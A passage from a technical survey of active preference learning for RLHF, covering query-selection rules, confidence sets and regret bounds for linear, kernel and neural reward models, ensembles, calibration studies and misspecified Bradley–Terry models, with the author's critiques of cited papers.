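The reversal happens because V weights a comparison of (3, 0) nine times as heavily as a comparison of (1, 0), although under the estimate its answer carries only 2.2 times as much information. The mismatch is worse for x = (6, 0), which V weights 36 times as heavily as (1, 0) although its answer carries about half as much information. Since longer segments have longer difference vectors, choosing by V favours long segments even when it is obvious which one is better.

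The next table includes a third rule, which uses H without the slope in front. The last column shows how many times in a row the learner would query its first choice before switching to the other pair.

| Score | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | First choice | Questions before it switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xᵀV⁻¹x | 0.220 | 0.091 | (3, 0) | 7 |
| xᵀH⁻¹x | 1.00 | 0.29 | (3, 0) | 51 |
| σ′(⟨x, θ̂⟩) · xᵀH⁻¹x | 0.049 | 0.071 | (0, 1) | 7 |

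The middle rule picks the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain. The gap of a lopsided pair stays uncertain for a long time because each answer gives little information about it, so the learner keeps asking about that pair. This is useful for measuring the gap but less so for deciding which segment is better. The estimated gap of (3, 0) is already 2.9 standard errors above zero, compared with only 0.5 for (0, 1), so more answers about (3, 0) would hardly affect which segment the learner considers better.

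### Prompts that random sampling misses

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies the middle rule to language models. The learner has a pool of prompts and several possible answers to each. In every round it chooses the prompt and two answers with the largest ‖x‖_{H⁻¹}, and a person compares those answers. After T rounds it averages all its estimates of θ* and picks the answer with the highest estimated reward for each prompt.

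They measure loss by the reward lost on the worst prompt in the pool, and prove that it falls like 1/√T. Their bound has a factor of √κ, where the bound for an earlier method by Mehta and colleagues had κ. The factor of √κ arises because the scores omit the slope. By the determinant argument, scores that include the slope add up to at most order d log T over all rounds, and a score without it can be κ times larger.

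Das and colleagues also show that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, all but one of N prompts have the difference vector (1, 0) between the better and the worse answer, and the unusual one has (−½, √3/2). With θ* = α(½, √3/2), the better answer's reward is higher by α/2 on every prompt. They set α = 2 log(N − 1), so people choose the better answer with probability 1 − 1/N. A learner that draws far fewer than N prompts will probably never see the unusual one and will probably see people choose the better answer every time. Its constrained estimate is then (α, 0), which ranks the two answers to the unusual prompt in the wrong order. For N = 10,000 prompts and T = 100 draws, this happens with probability 98%, and the loss on that prompt is 9.2.

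The active learner's first two queries cover both kinds of prompt. If both answers favour the better option, the constrained estimate with S = α equals θ*.

The example is narrower than the paper's summary that random sampling leads to a constant loss, because on any fixed problem, random sampling finds the unusual prompt once T is several times N. The loss is also large only because it is measured on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, it is below 0.001. Random sampling is therefore mainly a risk when rare prompts matter.

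Das and colleagues tested a batch version of the algorithm with two small language models, GPT-2 on film reviews and gemma-2b on a public dataset of preferences between assistant replies. They report a significant improvement over random sampling for both models.

### Comparing policies that could still be best

A learner that acts in an environment controls the difference vector only through the two policies it picks. It runs both, and a person compares the resulting trajectories. If regret matters, the choice of policies must also account for the reward lost by running a bad policy to gain information.

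Pacchiano and colleagues address this by comparing only policies that might be optimal. In their first algorithm, the learner knows how actions change the state and can compute the expected feature sum φ(π) of any policy. Each round has three steps.

1. Compute the projected estimate θ̂ from all answers so far.
2. Keep every policy π that no other policy clearly beats, meaning that ⟨φ(π) − φ(π′), θ̂⟩ + γ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖ ≥ 0 for every π′.
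3. Among the policies that remain, run the two with the largest ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖ and ask which trajectory is better.

The norms use the inverse of a design matrix built from the policies' expected feature sums, because the learner chooses policies and not trajectories. The multiplier γ is the radius of the ellipsoid plus a term that accounts for the difference between expected and observed features.

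In the last section's example with 5,700 comparisons, policy A gains 1.10 ± 0.31 over the current policy and B gains 1.22 ± 1.89. The learner drops the current policy because A's whole interval is above zero. B's lead over A is 0.12 ± 1.9, so either could be better and the learner keeps both. A pessimistic learner would choose A, but this one runs both policies and asks for comparisons of the resulting segments.

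If two trajectories differ by exactly (1, −3), the answer to a comparison between them is close to a coin flip and therefore informative. By the usual large-sample formula, 100 such answers reduce the standard error of B's lead from 0.18 to 0.14. With the old mix of comparisons, the same improvement would take about 4,800 answers.

The regret bound follows from the way the learner chooses the pair. Suppose the confidence set contains θ*, so that the best policy π* survives step 2. Each chosen policy also survived, so its estimated shortfall relative to π* is at most γ times their distance in the norm above. The error of the estimate adds at most the same amount again. And no two surviving policies are farther apart than the chosen pair, so the regret of the round is at most 2γ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖. Summing these norms with the determinant argument gives, over T rounds,

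regret ≤ 2γ · √(2dT log(1 + TB/(κd)))

where B bounds the norm of a trajectory's features. Up to logarithms this is of order κd√T when the feature and parameter bounds are constant. No algorithm can improve on d√T in general, as lower bounds for linear bandits show.

The printed γ contains 2κβ but should contain 4κβ, as in the corollary that justifies it. This correction at most doubles the bound. A remark after the theorem also incorrectly replaces κ with √κ for a suitable λ. Changing λ can reduce the factor to √κ only for the part of the radius β that comes from the penalty, not the part that comes from noise, so the bound keeps its factor of κ.

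In a second algorithm, the learner must also learn how actions change the state. The algorithm adds a bonus for each step through a rarely tried state-action pair, and the bonus shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits to that pair. The bound then has additional terms of order √T that grow with the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length.

### Why the pair is hard to find

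With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) policies that assign one action to each state, and about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of these policies. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm also has to consider policies that depend on the history, so it has far more candidates.

When the reward is known, the learner can find the best policy without trying every one. This is because a policy's total reward is linear in how often it visits each state-action pair, and standard planning methods solve such linear problems step by step. The distance ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖, however, is a convex function of those frequencies, and maximising a convex function is NP-hard in general. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a result of Efroni and colleagues that maximising such a bonus is intractable even with finitely many states and known transition probabilities.

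### Narrowing the search with demonstrations

One remedy is to start with fewer policies. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) assumes that the learner has n trajectories from an optimal expert. The learner uses these to fit a policy that imitates the expert and to estimate the transition probabilities. It then constructs a ball around this policy that contains the expert's policy with high probability, and runs the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues on the policies inside the ball.

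The ball measures how much two policies differ in the trajectories they produce, using the Hellinger distance between probability distributions. Its radius shrinks like 1/√n. Policies that produce similar trajectories have similar expected features, so every pair in the ball has a short difference vector and neither policy can be much worse than the expert's. The regret bound is of order

√T · √(log(1 + T/n)) + √(T/(nρ))

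up to constants and logarithms, where ρ is the smallest probability of any state-action pair that the expert ever visits at a given step. For fixed T the bound goes to zero as n grows.

But the constants are very large. For 10 states, 4 actions, episodes of 20 steps, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for the radius gives a ball that contains every policy until n exceeds 600,000. We therefore can't learn much about the guaranteed radius from the experiments. When Macuglia and colleagues varied the radius, a large radius constrained the search too little, while a very small one risked excluding the best policy.

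The experiments compared the method with pure imitation and with preference learning from scratch on two small discrete problems and two simulated robot tasks, with 20 runs each. The method had the lowest cumulative regret in all four. The experiments measured the regret of the policy that each algorithm currently ranked best, whereas the theorem counts the regret of the two policies the method runs. The search was slow even in the reduced set, and 200 rounds on the robot tasks took up to 8 hours.

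### Sampling a reward instead of searching

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid the search over pairs by using Thompson sampling, which Du and colleagues used for ratings. In each round, the learner draws a reward parameter from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance β²V⁻¹, plans for that reward, runs the resulting policy and the policy from the previous round, and asks for a comparison. Each round requires solving only one planning problem, which any standard reinforcement learning method can do approximately.

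The samples vary most in the directions that the comparisons have tested least, so the learner tries policies that would be good if the uncertain weights were favourable. A sample from this distribution typically lies about √d times farther from θ̂ than the boundary of the ellipsoid. That extra spread gives the sampled reward a probability of at least 1/(4√(eπ)), or 8.5%, of being optimistic, meaning that it promises at least as large an improvement over the previous policy as any parameter in the ellipsoid does. About one optimistic round in twelve is enough for the proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T rounds is of order

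√(κd³T log³(dT/δ))

Compared with κd√T, the bound has an extra factor of √d from the wider sampling, but the ellipsoid based on the likelihood ratio reduces it by a factor of √κ. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the two bounds are about equal for d = 10 and κ = 9.5. For the same d and κ = 57, the newer bound is less than half as large.

If only the final policy matters, the learner can draw its rewards around zero instead of θ̂. It then ignores what it already believes to be good and pursues uncertain directions only. The regret along the way can grow in proportion to T. At the end, the learner averages its estimates and plans for the average, and the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most order

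√(κd³ log³(dT/δ)/T)

The method needs about κd³/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the best policy, while an earlier method by Wang and colleagues needed κ²d³/ε². Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can achieve both guarantees.

### Two samples from a posterior

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also focuses only on the quality of the final policy. The learner keeps a posterior distribution over rewards and transition probabilities. In each round it draws two independent samples from the posterior and computes a policy for each, and a person compares the two resulting trajectories. As the posterior narrows, the two policies become more alike, and they differ mainly where the rewards or transitions are still uncertain.

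The learner starts with N comparisons that somebody collected earlier. Two numbers describe the rater's competence: how consistently the rater chooses the segment they believe to be better, and how close their idea of the reward is to θ*. The posterior gives less weight to the old answers when the rater is less competent. After K new rounds, the expected loss of the final policy is, up to logarithms, at most of order

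√(ω · |S|²|A|H³/K)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and H is the length of an episode. The factor ω falls exponentially with N. The guarantee is an average over the prior, so unlike a confidence set it doesn't hold for every θ*.

The formula for ω looks too favourable. It depends on N and an upper limit on the rater's error rate, but not on which states the old trajectories visit. For 100 comparisons and an error limit of 10%, ω is about 10⁻⁸. In a problem with 1,000 equally likely starting states, 100 pairs of trajectories leave at least 800 unseen, and if each state has its own rewards, the data give no information about the right action in the unseen states. The bound can't hold for every dataset without a further condition on which states the data cover.

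Computing the posterior exactly is difficult, so the practical version approximates a sample from it by fitting a penalised likelihood to randomly reweighted data. It keeps each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, and it also randomises the centre of the penalty. In two standard test problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, with N = 1,000 and five runs, this version had lower regret than the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues and an earlier posterior-sampling method. The test against Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm was uneven, because that algorithm cannot use old comparisons and started without any. Agnihotri and colleagues also tried their method on image generation, using a dataset of over 500,000 human preferences, and show examples in which its images scored higher than those of the earlier posterior-sampling method.

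### Asking in batches

All these algorithms need an answer in every round, so a person has to be available throughout. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues add a version that collects a batch of trajectory pairs before asking about any of them. During collection, the learner keeps θ̂ and V fixed. It still samples rewards and runs policies, but now pairs them with the best policy for θ̂. It stops collecting when asking about every collected pair would multiply det V by more than 1 + C, where C is a chosen constant.

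It then selects questions from the batch with the greedy D-optimal method and stops when det V reaches the value it would have after asking about every pair once. Suppose a batch consists of the 50 pairs of the running example and V starts as the identity. Asking about every pair once gives a determinant of 451. The greedy method alternates between the two kinds of pair and reaches 21 × 22 = 462 after 41 questions, nine fewer than asking about every pair.

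It saves them by asking about some (0, 1) pairs more than once. The theory assumes that each repeat gives an independent answer, which is doubtful if the same person answers both times.

Up to constants, the regret bound grows only by a factor of √(1 + C). If D is the largest norm of a difference vector, the number of batches is at most

d · log(1 + TD²/(λd)) / log(1 + C)

With d = 10, D = 1, λ = 2, C = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 90 batches, with an average of 111 pairs each. Several people can answer the questions in a batch at the same time. The proof assumes that the selected questions always raise det V as much as asking about every pair would. The greedy method guarantees only 63% of the best increase in log det V, so a safe limit on the number of batches is about 1.6 times higher.

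### The cartpole experiment

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues test the algorithms on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole by moving left and right. A program generated the preferences from the task's built-in reward function. Each of ten runs had 30 rounds with five pairs of trajectories per round, so a run used at most 150 comparisons. Each trajectory had 150 steps.

The experiments compared three versions of the learner. One collects comparisons in every round, one collects them in batches for every pair of segments, and one collects them in batches for a D-optimal selection of pairs. All three performed almost as well as a standard learner that observed the true reward about 4.9 million times. The version with D-optimal selection reached the highest reward and needed significantly fewer comparisons than the other two. It also needed the fewest in the variant that explores only to improve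 the final policy.

The experiment doesn't test the guarantee, because the learner used a smaller ellipsoid than the theory requires. The ellipsoid's radius β was 0.01 plus the larger of 1 and log t, which is at most about 3.4 over 30 rounds. Even with a single feature and κ at its smallest possible value of 4, the corrected formula gives a radius of at least 5.6 for δ = 0.05. Cartpole is also an easy task, and the paper lists harder tasks and human answers as the next step.

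### How many questions are unavoidable

No selection rule can greatly reduce the number of comparisons on every problem. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in the worst case, a learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to T to keep its regret over T rounds of order √T.

With q answers, a learner can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 1/√q between two options. If the best option is better by that much, a learner that keeps choosing the other loses about T/√q over T rounds. For T = 10,000 and q = 100, that loss is 1,000, ten times √T. By this rough calculation, q has to be of order T to bring the loss down to order √T.

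The learner needs the most comparisons when the best actions are nearly tied, and it can stop asking much earlier when one is clearly better. Sekhari and colleagues give an algorithm that uses this. In each round, the learner sees a situation, such as a prompt, and chooses two actions. It keeps every preference function that fits the earlier answers well enough and lists the actions that are best under at least one of them. If the list has more than one action, it asks for a comparison. Otherwise, it takes the only action listed.

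Let Δ be the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other in any situation, and let d here be a measure of how complex the class of preference functions is. Up to logarithms and factors such as the number of actions,

regret ≤ min(√T, d/Δ) and number of questions ≤ min(T, d²/Δ²)

For d = 10, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the number of questions is of order 10,000, or 1% of the rounds. If Δ is 0.01 instead, the second bound is as large as T and guarantees no saving. The learner doesn't need to know Δ.

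D-optimal selection instead saves questions by leaving out pairs that are redundant within a batch, whether or not there is a clear winner. But it has no stopping rule, so the learner keeps asking about every new batch even after the best policy is no longer in doubt. Sekhari and colleagues' rule would stop at that point, but it compares single actions. With trajectories, the learner would have to check whether more than one policy could still be best, which is the computation that makes Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm impractical.

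## Reward models that are not linear

The last algorithm in the previous section kept every preference function that fitted the earlier answers well enough, without a parameter vector or a design matrix. A set built the same way replaces the ellipsoid when the reward is not linear in known features, for example when a neural network computes it.

### Functions that fit nearly as well as the best one

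Take a class of candidate reward functions, and let ℓ(r) be the negative log-likelihood of the answers under candidate r. Let r̂ be the candidate with the smallest ℓ. The confidence set is

{ r in the class : ℓ(r) − ℓ(r̂) ≤ β² }

Zhan and colleagues used a set of this form for fixed datasets. Only the radius needs a new argument. The rest of the proof for the likelihood-ratio set still applies, because the ratio exp(ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r)), where r* is the true reward function, is a martingale with expected value 1 for any candidate r, linear or not.

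If the class has N members, one can average the N ratios with equal weights. With probability at least 1 − δ the average stays below 1/δ in all rounds, so no single ratio reaches N/δ. This gives

β² = log N + log(1/δ)

For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, β² is 16.8, and doubling the number of candidates adds only 0.7.

Most classes are infinite, but many of their members are nearly identical. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within ε of one of them. Here "within ε" means that the two functions' reward gaps differ by at most ε on every pair of segments. A change of ε in the gap changes the log-likelihood of one answer by at most ε. Replacing r̂ with its nearest neighbour in the cover therefore costs at most nε over n comparisons, and with ε = 1/n the radius for all rounds up to n is

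β² = log N(1/n) + log(1/δ) + 1

For linear rewards with ‖θ‖ ≤ S and ‖x‖ ≤ 1, the covering number is at most (1 + 2S/ε)^d. With ε = 1/n, the logarithm of this bound is d log(1 + 2Sn), which again depends on the dimension d. In the running example with 50 comparisons and S = 2, β² is 14.6, close to the 14.2 that the volume argument gives with the same bound on the slope.

Richer classes have much larger covering numbers. Suppose a person compares single steps, each described by d numbers between 0 and 1, and we assume only that the reward changes no faster than these numbers do. Then log N(ε) grows like (1/ε)^d. The best tolerance is larger than 1/n, and β² grows like n^(d/(d+1)), which is √n for one input and n^0.9 for nine. The evidence against a clearly wrong function grows in proportion to n, so the set still excludes it eventually, but with nine inputs this needs a very large number of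 comparisons.

The coverage guarantee still holds in full as long as the function class contains the true reward function. But the uncertainty about a new pair of segments no longer has a formula. The learner has to search the confidence set for the functions that give the largest and smallest reward gap between the two segments, and for neural networks this search is not convex.

Counting parameters also gives a radius too large to be useful for large networks. The log covering number of a network is roughly the number of parameters times a logarithm. If the network has more parameters than there are answers, the confidence set can't even rule out that people have no preferences, for the same reason as in the earlier example with 100 features and 700 comparisons.

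### Preferences without a reward function

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, model the probability f(τ₁, τ₂) that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂, without assuming that a reward function exists. The only constraint built into their function class is f(τ₁, τ₂) + f(τ₂, τ₁) = 1. They also assume that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. Three worse policies may still form a cycle in which each beats the next, which the Bradley–Terry model rules out for trajectories.

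They estimate the preference function by least squares. The estimate f̂ minimises the sum of (f − y)² over past comparisons, and the confidence set contains every f in the class with

Σₜ (f̂ − f)² ≤ 8 log(2K · N(1/K)/δ)

The sum runs over the pairs people have compared, K is the planned number of episodes, and N counts functions up to a tolerance in probability. Least squares works because the expected value of an answer is the true preference probability.

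The constants are large. In the running example with 5,700 comparisons and S = 2, the right-hand side is 237. The estimated probability for the first kind of comparison could then be off by up to 0.23, while the likelihood-ratio set allows an error of about 0.045. However, the wider set covers the true preference function without the Bradley–Terry assumption, even when the learner chooses the pairs adaptively. It also contains no κ, because it constrains probabilities without converting them into rewards.

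### The eluder dimension

The covering number determines how large the confidence set is, but not how many comparisons the learner needs before the functions in the set nearly agree on the pairs it asks about. Suppose there are a million pairs of segments, and each candidate function predicts a preference probability of 50% for every pair except one, where it predicts 90%. The exceptional pair is different for each function. The log covering number is only 13.8, but an answer about one pair reveals little about the others, so the learner may have to ask about almost all of them.

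The eluder dimension measures this. A new pair is independent of the earlier ones, at scale α, if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier pairs (the square root of their summed squared differences is at most α) but differ by at least α on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is independent of those before it, at some common scale no smaller than α. Roughly, it counts how many times a learner can meet a pair about which it has learned little from its earlier questions. In the example, it is about a million.

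When preference probabilities are linear in d features, the eluder dimension is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor. If an increasing function such as σ turns the linear score into a probability, the bound is multiplied by r², where r is the ratio of the function's largest slope to its smallest. For the Bradley–Terry model, r = κ/4, so r² is about 200 when the largest reward gap is 4 and over 500,000 when it is 8.

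Chen and colleagues measure regret by how often the best policy would beat the two chosen ones, beyond half the time. Writing d_E for the eluder dimension, the part of their regret bound that comes from unknown preferences is of order

√(d_E · K · log(N(1/K)/δ))

up to logarithms. A similar term, with an extra factor of √H for episodes of H steps, accounts for unknown transitions. In the linear case the bounds become d√K and d√(HK), which match a lower bound except for the √H. For Bradley–Terry rewards the first bound is of order κd√K. The exponential factor that was absent from the confidence set therefore returns through the eluder dimension.

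The algorithm chooses its two policies the same way as Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is just as hard to compute. Chen and colleagues also extend it to n trajectories per episode, with a separate answer for each pair, which reduces the preference term by a factor of √n for the same number of trajectories. The extension does not cover rankings of n trajectories.

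### Kernel rewards

A kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two steps z and z′ are, and a kernel model builds the reward function from weighted sums of these similarities. The model is still linear, but in infinitely many features. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) uses kernel models for both rewards and transitions. In its setting, the learner knows the kernel, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and people compare whole episodes of H steps.

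The regularised estimate is computable because it is a weighted sum of difference vectors, as in the linear case. The learner only has to find one weight per comparison. An ellipsoid survives too, with a radius that does not mention d:

‖θ* − θ̂‖_V ≤ 3Hκ · [ 2√(2 log(1/δ) + log det(I + Q/τ)) + √τ ]

Here τ is the penalty strength, V is the design matrix with τ in place of λ, and Q is the matrix of inner products between the difference vectors of past comparisons. Q has one row per comparison, so the determinant is finite even though V has infinitely many dimensions.

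The log-determinant replaces d as a count of the directions in which the data outweigh the penalty. If the kernel's jth eigenvalue falls like j^(−p), where a larger p means smoother functions, there are about (n/τ)^(1/p) such directions after n comparisons. For the widely used Matérn kernels, p = 2ν/m + 1, where ν is a smoothness parameter and m is the number of inputs that describe a step.

The regret bound over K episodes is of order K to the power 1 − (p − 1)²/(2p(p + 1)), times κ and powers of H. The table gives the values of these formulas for ν = 2.5 and τ = 1.

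| Rewards | p | Directions that stand out, n = 10,000 | Regret bound grows like | Episodes needed to halve the average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in d features | – | at most d | K^0.5 | 4 times as many |
| Kernel, 2 inputs | 3.5 | 14 | K^0.80 | 33 times as many |
| Kernel, 10 inputs | 1.5 | 460 | K^0.97 | about a billion times as many |

The slow rates come mainly from the unknown transitions. To plan, the learner estimates the expected value of the next state, using a value function that it computed from the same data. The error bound must therefore hold for all possible value functions at once, which requires a cover. Halving the tolerance adds only a constant to the log covering number when the features are linear, but with ten inputs it multiplies the two terms of the kernel bound by 16 and 256. Pavlovic and colleagues choose the tolerance and the penalties together to balance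 these effects. They present their algorithm as the first for this setting whose average regret provably goes to zero for all Matérn kernels. It runs in polynomial time.

Coverage holds if the kernel is right and the reward's norm is at most 1. But the set is very large because κ grows exponentially with the episode length H. For H = 10 and δ = 0.05, κ is about 22,000 and the radius is at least 3.9 million. Even after a billion comparisons of the same pair, the ellipsoid would allow an error of more than 100 in the pair's reward gap, although the gap can't exceed 10.

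### A linear layer on frozen features

Reward models for language models often use the setup that Zhu and colleagues analysed, a linear output layer on the features φ of a frozen pre-trained network. *RewardUQ*, a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes this approach under the name Bayesian linear head. In *RewardUQ* (2026), the interval for one answer's reward is

estimate ± 0.5 · √(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

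with the unweighted design matrix V, which the paper adopts from Das and colleagues because it is cheap to update. The interval has the shape of the design-matrix ellipsoid, but its multiplier of 0.5 is a fixed setting and not a radius from a theorem. The corrected ellipsoid needs at least 5.6 for a single feature, and more for each further feature.

The paper bounds a preference probability by combining the upper end of one answer's interval with the lower end of the other's. This counts uncertainty that the two answers share; a reference policy solves the same problem for pessimism. In Zhu and colleagues' example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), after 99 comparisons and with λ = 1, the two answers' square roots add up to 2.0, but the square root for the difference vector is 0.1. The intervals can be too wide because of the shared uncertainty and too narrow because of the multiplier.

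A linear layer on frozen features could in principle keep the whole guarantee if it used a proven radius and the true reward were linear in those features. If developers also train the earlier layers on the same answers, the difference vectors depend on those answers, and the round-by-round proof fails.

Even with frozen features, the proven radius of the confidence set is large. LLaMA2-7B represents a response as a vector of 4,096 numbers. At that dimension, with S = 2 and the likelihood-ratio radius, excluding a reward of zero everywhere would take at least about 32,000 comparisons, whatever their outcomes.

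### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same task from different random starting points. The spread of their predictions for a pair substitutes for the width of a confidence set, as in the system of Christiano and colleagues. One version in *RewardUQ* trains 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model and sets its bounds at the mean prediction plus or minus two standard deviations.

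Its training objective has two extra penalties. One keeps each network's weights near their random starting values, so that the networks stay different where the data don't constrain them. The other pulls the two rewards in each comparison towards a sum of zero. Without this second penalty, each network could add a different constant to its rewards, which comparisons can't detect, and the networks would seem to disagree on every input.

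A linear model shows why disagreement can be a poor substitute for width. Suppose each member starts from a weight drawn from the prior and trains on all the answers. In the notation of the regularised estimate, the spread between members is about √λ/(nσ′ + λ), while the posterior standard deviation is 1/√(nσ′ + λ). In the running example these are 0.11 and 0.33 for the first weight. With ten times as many comparisons they are 0.012 and 0.11. The spread shrinks like 1/n, while the real uncertainty shrinks only like 1/√n, because all members share the same noise in the answers. Training each member on a different random resample of the data reduces this problem. With or without resampling, disagreement does not reveal errors that all members inherit from the same frozen network, and no part of the coverage guarantee holds.

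Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, try to reduce the number of dimensions to a manageable level. They first train a network on a small initial dataset and record the main directions in which its weights move. They then let the weights change only along those directions. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, updates a normal distribution over the few coordinates along these directions after each answer.

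The learner can then sample many reward models with little computation and choose the pair of segments whose comparison would give the most information about which model is right. If two sampled models give the first segment a 95% and a 5% chance of being preferred, an answer provides 0.71 bits of information about which is right. If both predict 50%, it provides none. On segments from standard datasets of simulated control tasks, Zhou and Biyik report calibration equal to or better than that of four other Bayesian methods, and much shorter running times. The region is again an ellipsoid, but it is an approximate credible region because its probability content relies on a normal approximation and on the assumption that the chosen directions are sufficient.

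### A reward model constrained by the answers

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, starts from a likelihood-based confidence set and the pessimistic rule. In each round of the theoretical algorithm, the learner first looks for an exploratory policy whose expected features differ from those of the previous round's policy in the least tested direction, and collects a comparison between the two policies. It then applies the pessimistic rule with the previous round's policy as the reference.

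For rewards that are linear in d fixed features, the regret over K rounds is at most of order κd√K, and the lower bound is of order d√K. With separate weights for each of the H tokens of an answer, the upper bound is of order κdH^(3/2)√K and the lower bound is of order dH√K. The regret includes only the policies from the second step, not the reward lost by running exploratory policies.

The practical version replaces the set with a penalty, as Zhan and colleagues had suggested. The reward model is a linear layer on a frozen language model, and training pushes it to minimise

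(the policy's gain over the previous policy) − w · (log-likelihood of all answers so far)

where w is a fixed weight. With linear rewards we can compare this penalty with the set it replaces. Let z be the difference in expected features between the two policies. A set with slack ζ lowers the estimated gain by about √(2ζ)·‖z‖_{H⁻¹}, where H is the Hessian, whereas the penalty lowers it by ‖z‖²_{H⁻¹}/w. A hundred times as many comparisons reduce the first amount tenfold, apart from the slow growth of ζ, but the second a hundredfold. The penalised version therefore loses its caution faster than the theory permits, and it has no coverage guarantee.

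Jia ran 300 rounds of 32 comparisons each, with preference labels from GPT-4 rather than people. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses one.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 48.4 | 63.6 |
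| DPO, fixed dataset | 49.7 | 65.9 |
| PPO, fixed dataset | 49.2 | 67.2 |
| DPO, new comparisons each round | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| PPO, new comparisons each round | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| Imitating the best of ten answers | 49.6 | 67.5 |
| Jia's method, one reward per answer | 57.1 | 71.8 |
| Jia's method, one reward per token | 57.6 | 72.4 |

The gains over the best alternative are 6.8 and 4.8 points. Contrary to the paper's claim, the method does not beat every baseline on all five benchmarks. With Qwen2-7B, imitating the best of ten answers scored 68.2 on one benchmark, against 68.0 for the method. Fitting the reward model first and optimising the policy afterwards reduced performance significantly, which suggests that the worst-case step helps. The reward model failed to learn with w = 0, while 0.04 and 0.1 worked about equally well. The 9,600 comparisons are far fewer than the 32,000 needed for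 a confidence set with the proven radius to exclude a reward of zero, so coverage can't explain the method's success.

### What calibration studies measure

Even without a theorem, one can check a reward model's probabilities against data. If a model is calibrated, people prefer the first answer in, for example, 70% of the comparisons for which it predicts 70%. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. A model that ranks answers correctly can still have a large ECE if its rewards are scaled too large or too small, because scaling up the rewards moves the predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

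*RewardUQ* also defines an interval error, which counts only how far the average lower bound in a bin exceeds the observed frequency, or how far the average upper bound falls below it. The paper trained models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on up to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs. The ECE was typically below 0.10 and the interval error below 0.04. One exception was the ensemble of small networks, whose interval error rose sharply on a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model. The Bayesian linear head had the best combination of accuracy and confidence in most settings, though not all. Starting from a network already tuned for reward modelling made a large difference, especially for the methods that freeze it.

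The paper chose its training settings partly for low calibration error on held-out data, so untuned models may do worse. A small interval error is also a much weaker property than coverage. Intervals from 0 to 1 have zero error. The error is also zero if two comparisons in the same bin both have a lower bound of 60% and their true probabilities are 40% and 80%. The true probabilities average 60%, which matches the bound, even though the bound is wrong for the first comparison.

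Other studies report calibration of the predictions alone. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) groups scores into bad, normal and good, and compares three 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, the baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| The paper's probabilistic reward model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| The same model with its additional fine-tuning method | 90.9% | 5.2% |

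Accuracy and calibration improve together here, but they don't always. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested existing reward models on choosing the best of four answers and found that well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect.

These benchmarks can't check the probability for a single pair, because one label per pair doesn't show how often people would choose each answer. Such a check is possible for process reward models, which estimate the probability that a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer. One can complete the same solution many times and count the successes. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), these models consistently overestimated this probability, and by more on harder problems and when a weaker language model wrote the solutions. Recalibration removed most of the bias. Process reward models learn from correctness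 rather than preferences, so the result doesn't apply directly to models trained on preferences, but it shows that a reward model's confidence can depend on which system produced the behaviour it scores.

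## When people do not answer as the model assumes

All the coverage guarantees assume that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, the set will still shrink as answers accumulate, but not necessarily around the person's reward.

### What the set shrinks towards

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a Bradley–Terry fit estimates when the model is wrong. With unlimited data, the fit minimises the KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often people compare each pair. The best-fitting parameter therefore depends on which pairs are in the data as well as on what people want.

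Suppose people follow the model with a single weight θ* = 1, except that they choose at random in 10% of comparisons. (Christiano and colleagues built the same 10% into their preference model.) The first segment then wins with probability 0.05 + 0.9σ(x). At x = 4 this probability is 93.4% instead of 98.2%, and the best-fitting weight is 0.66. At x = 1 it is 70.8% instead of 73.1%, and the best-fitting weight is 0.89. If half the comparisons have x = 4 and half have x = 1, the best-fitting weight is 0.70.

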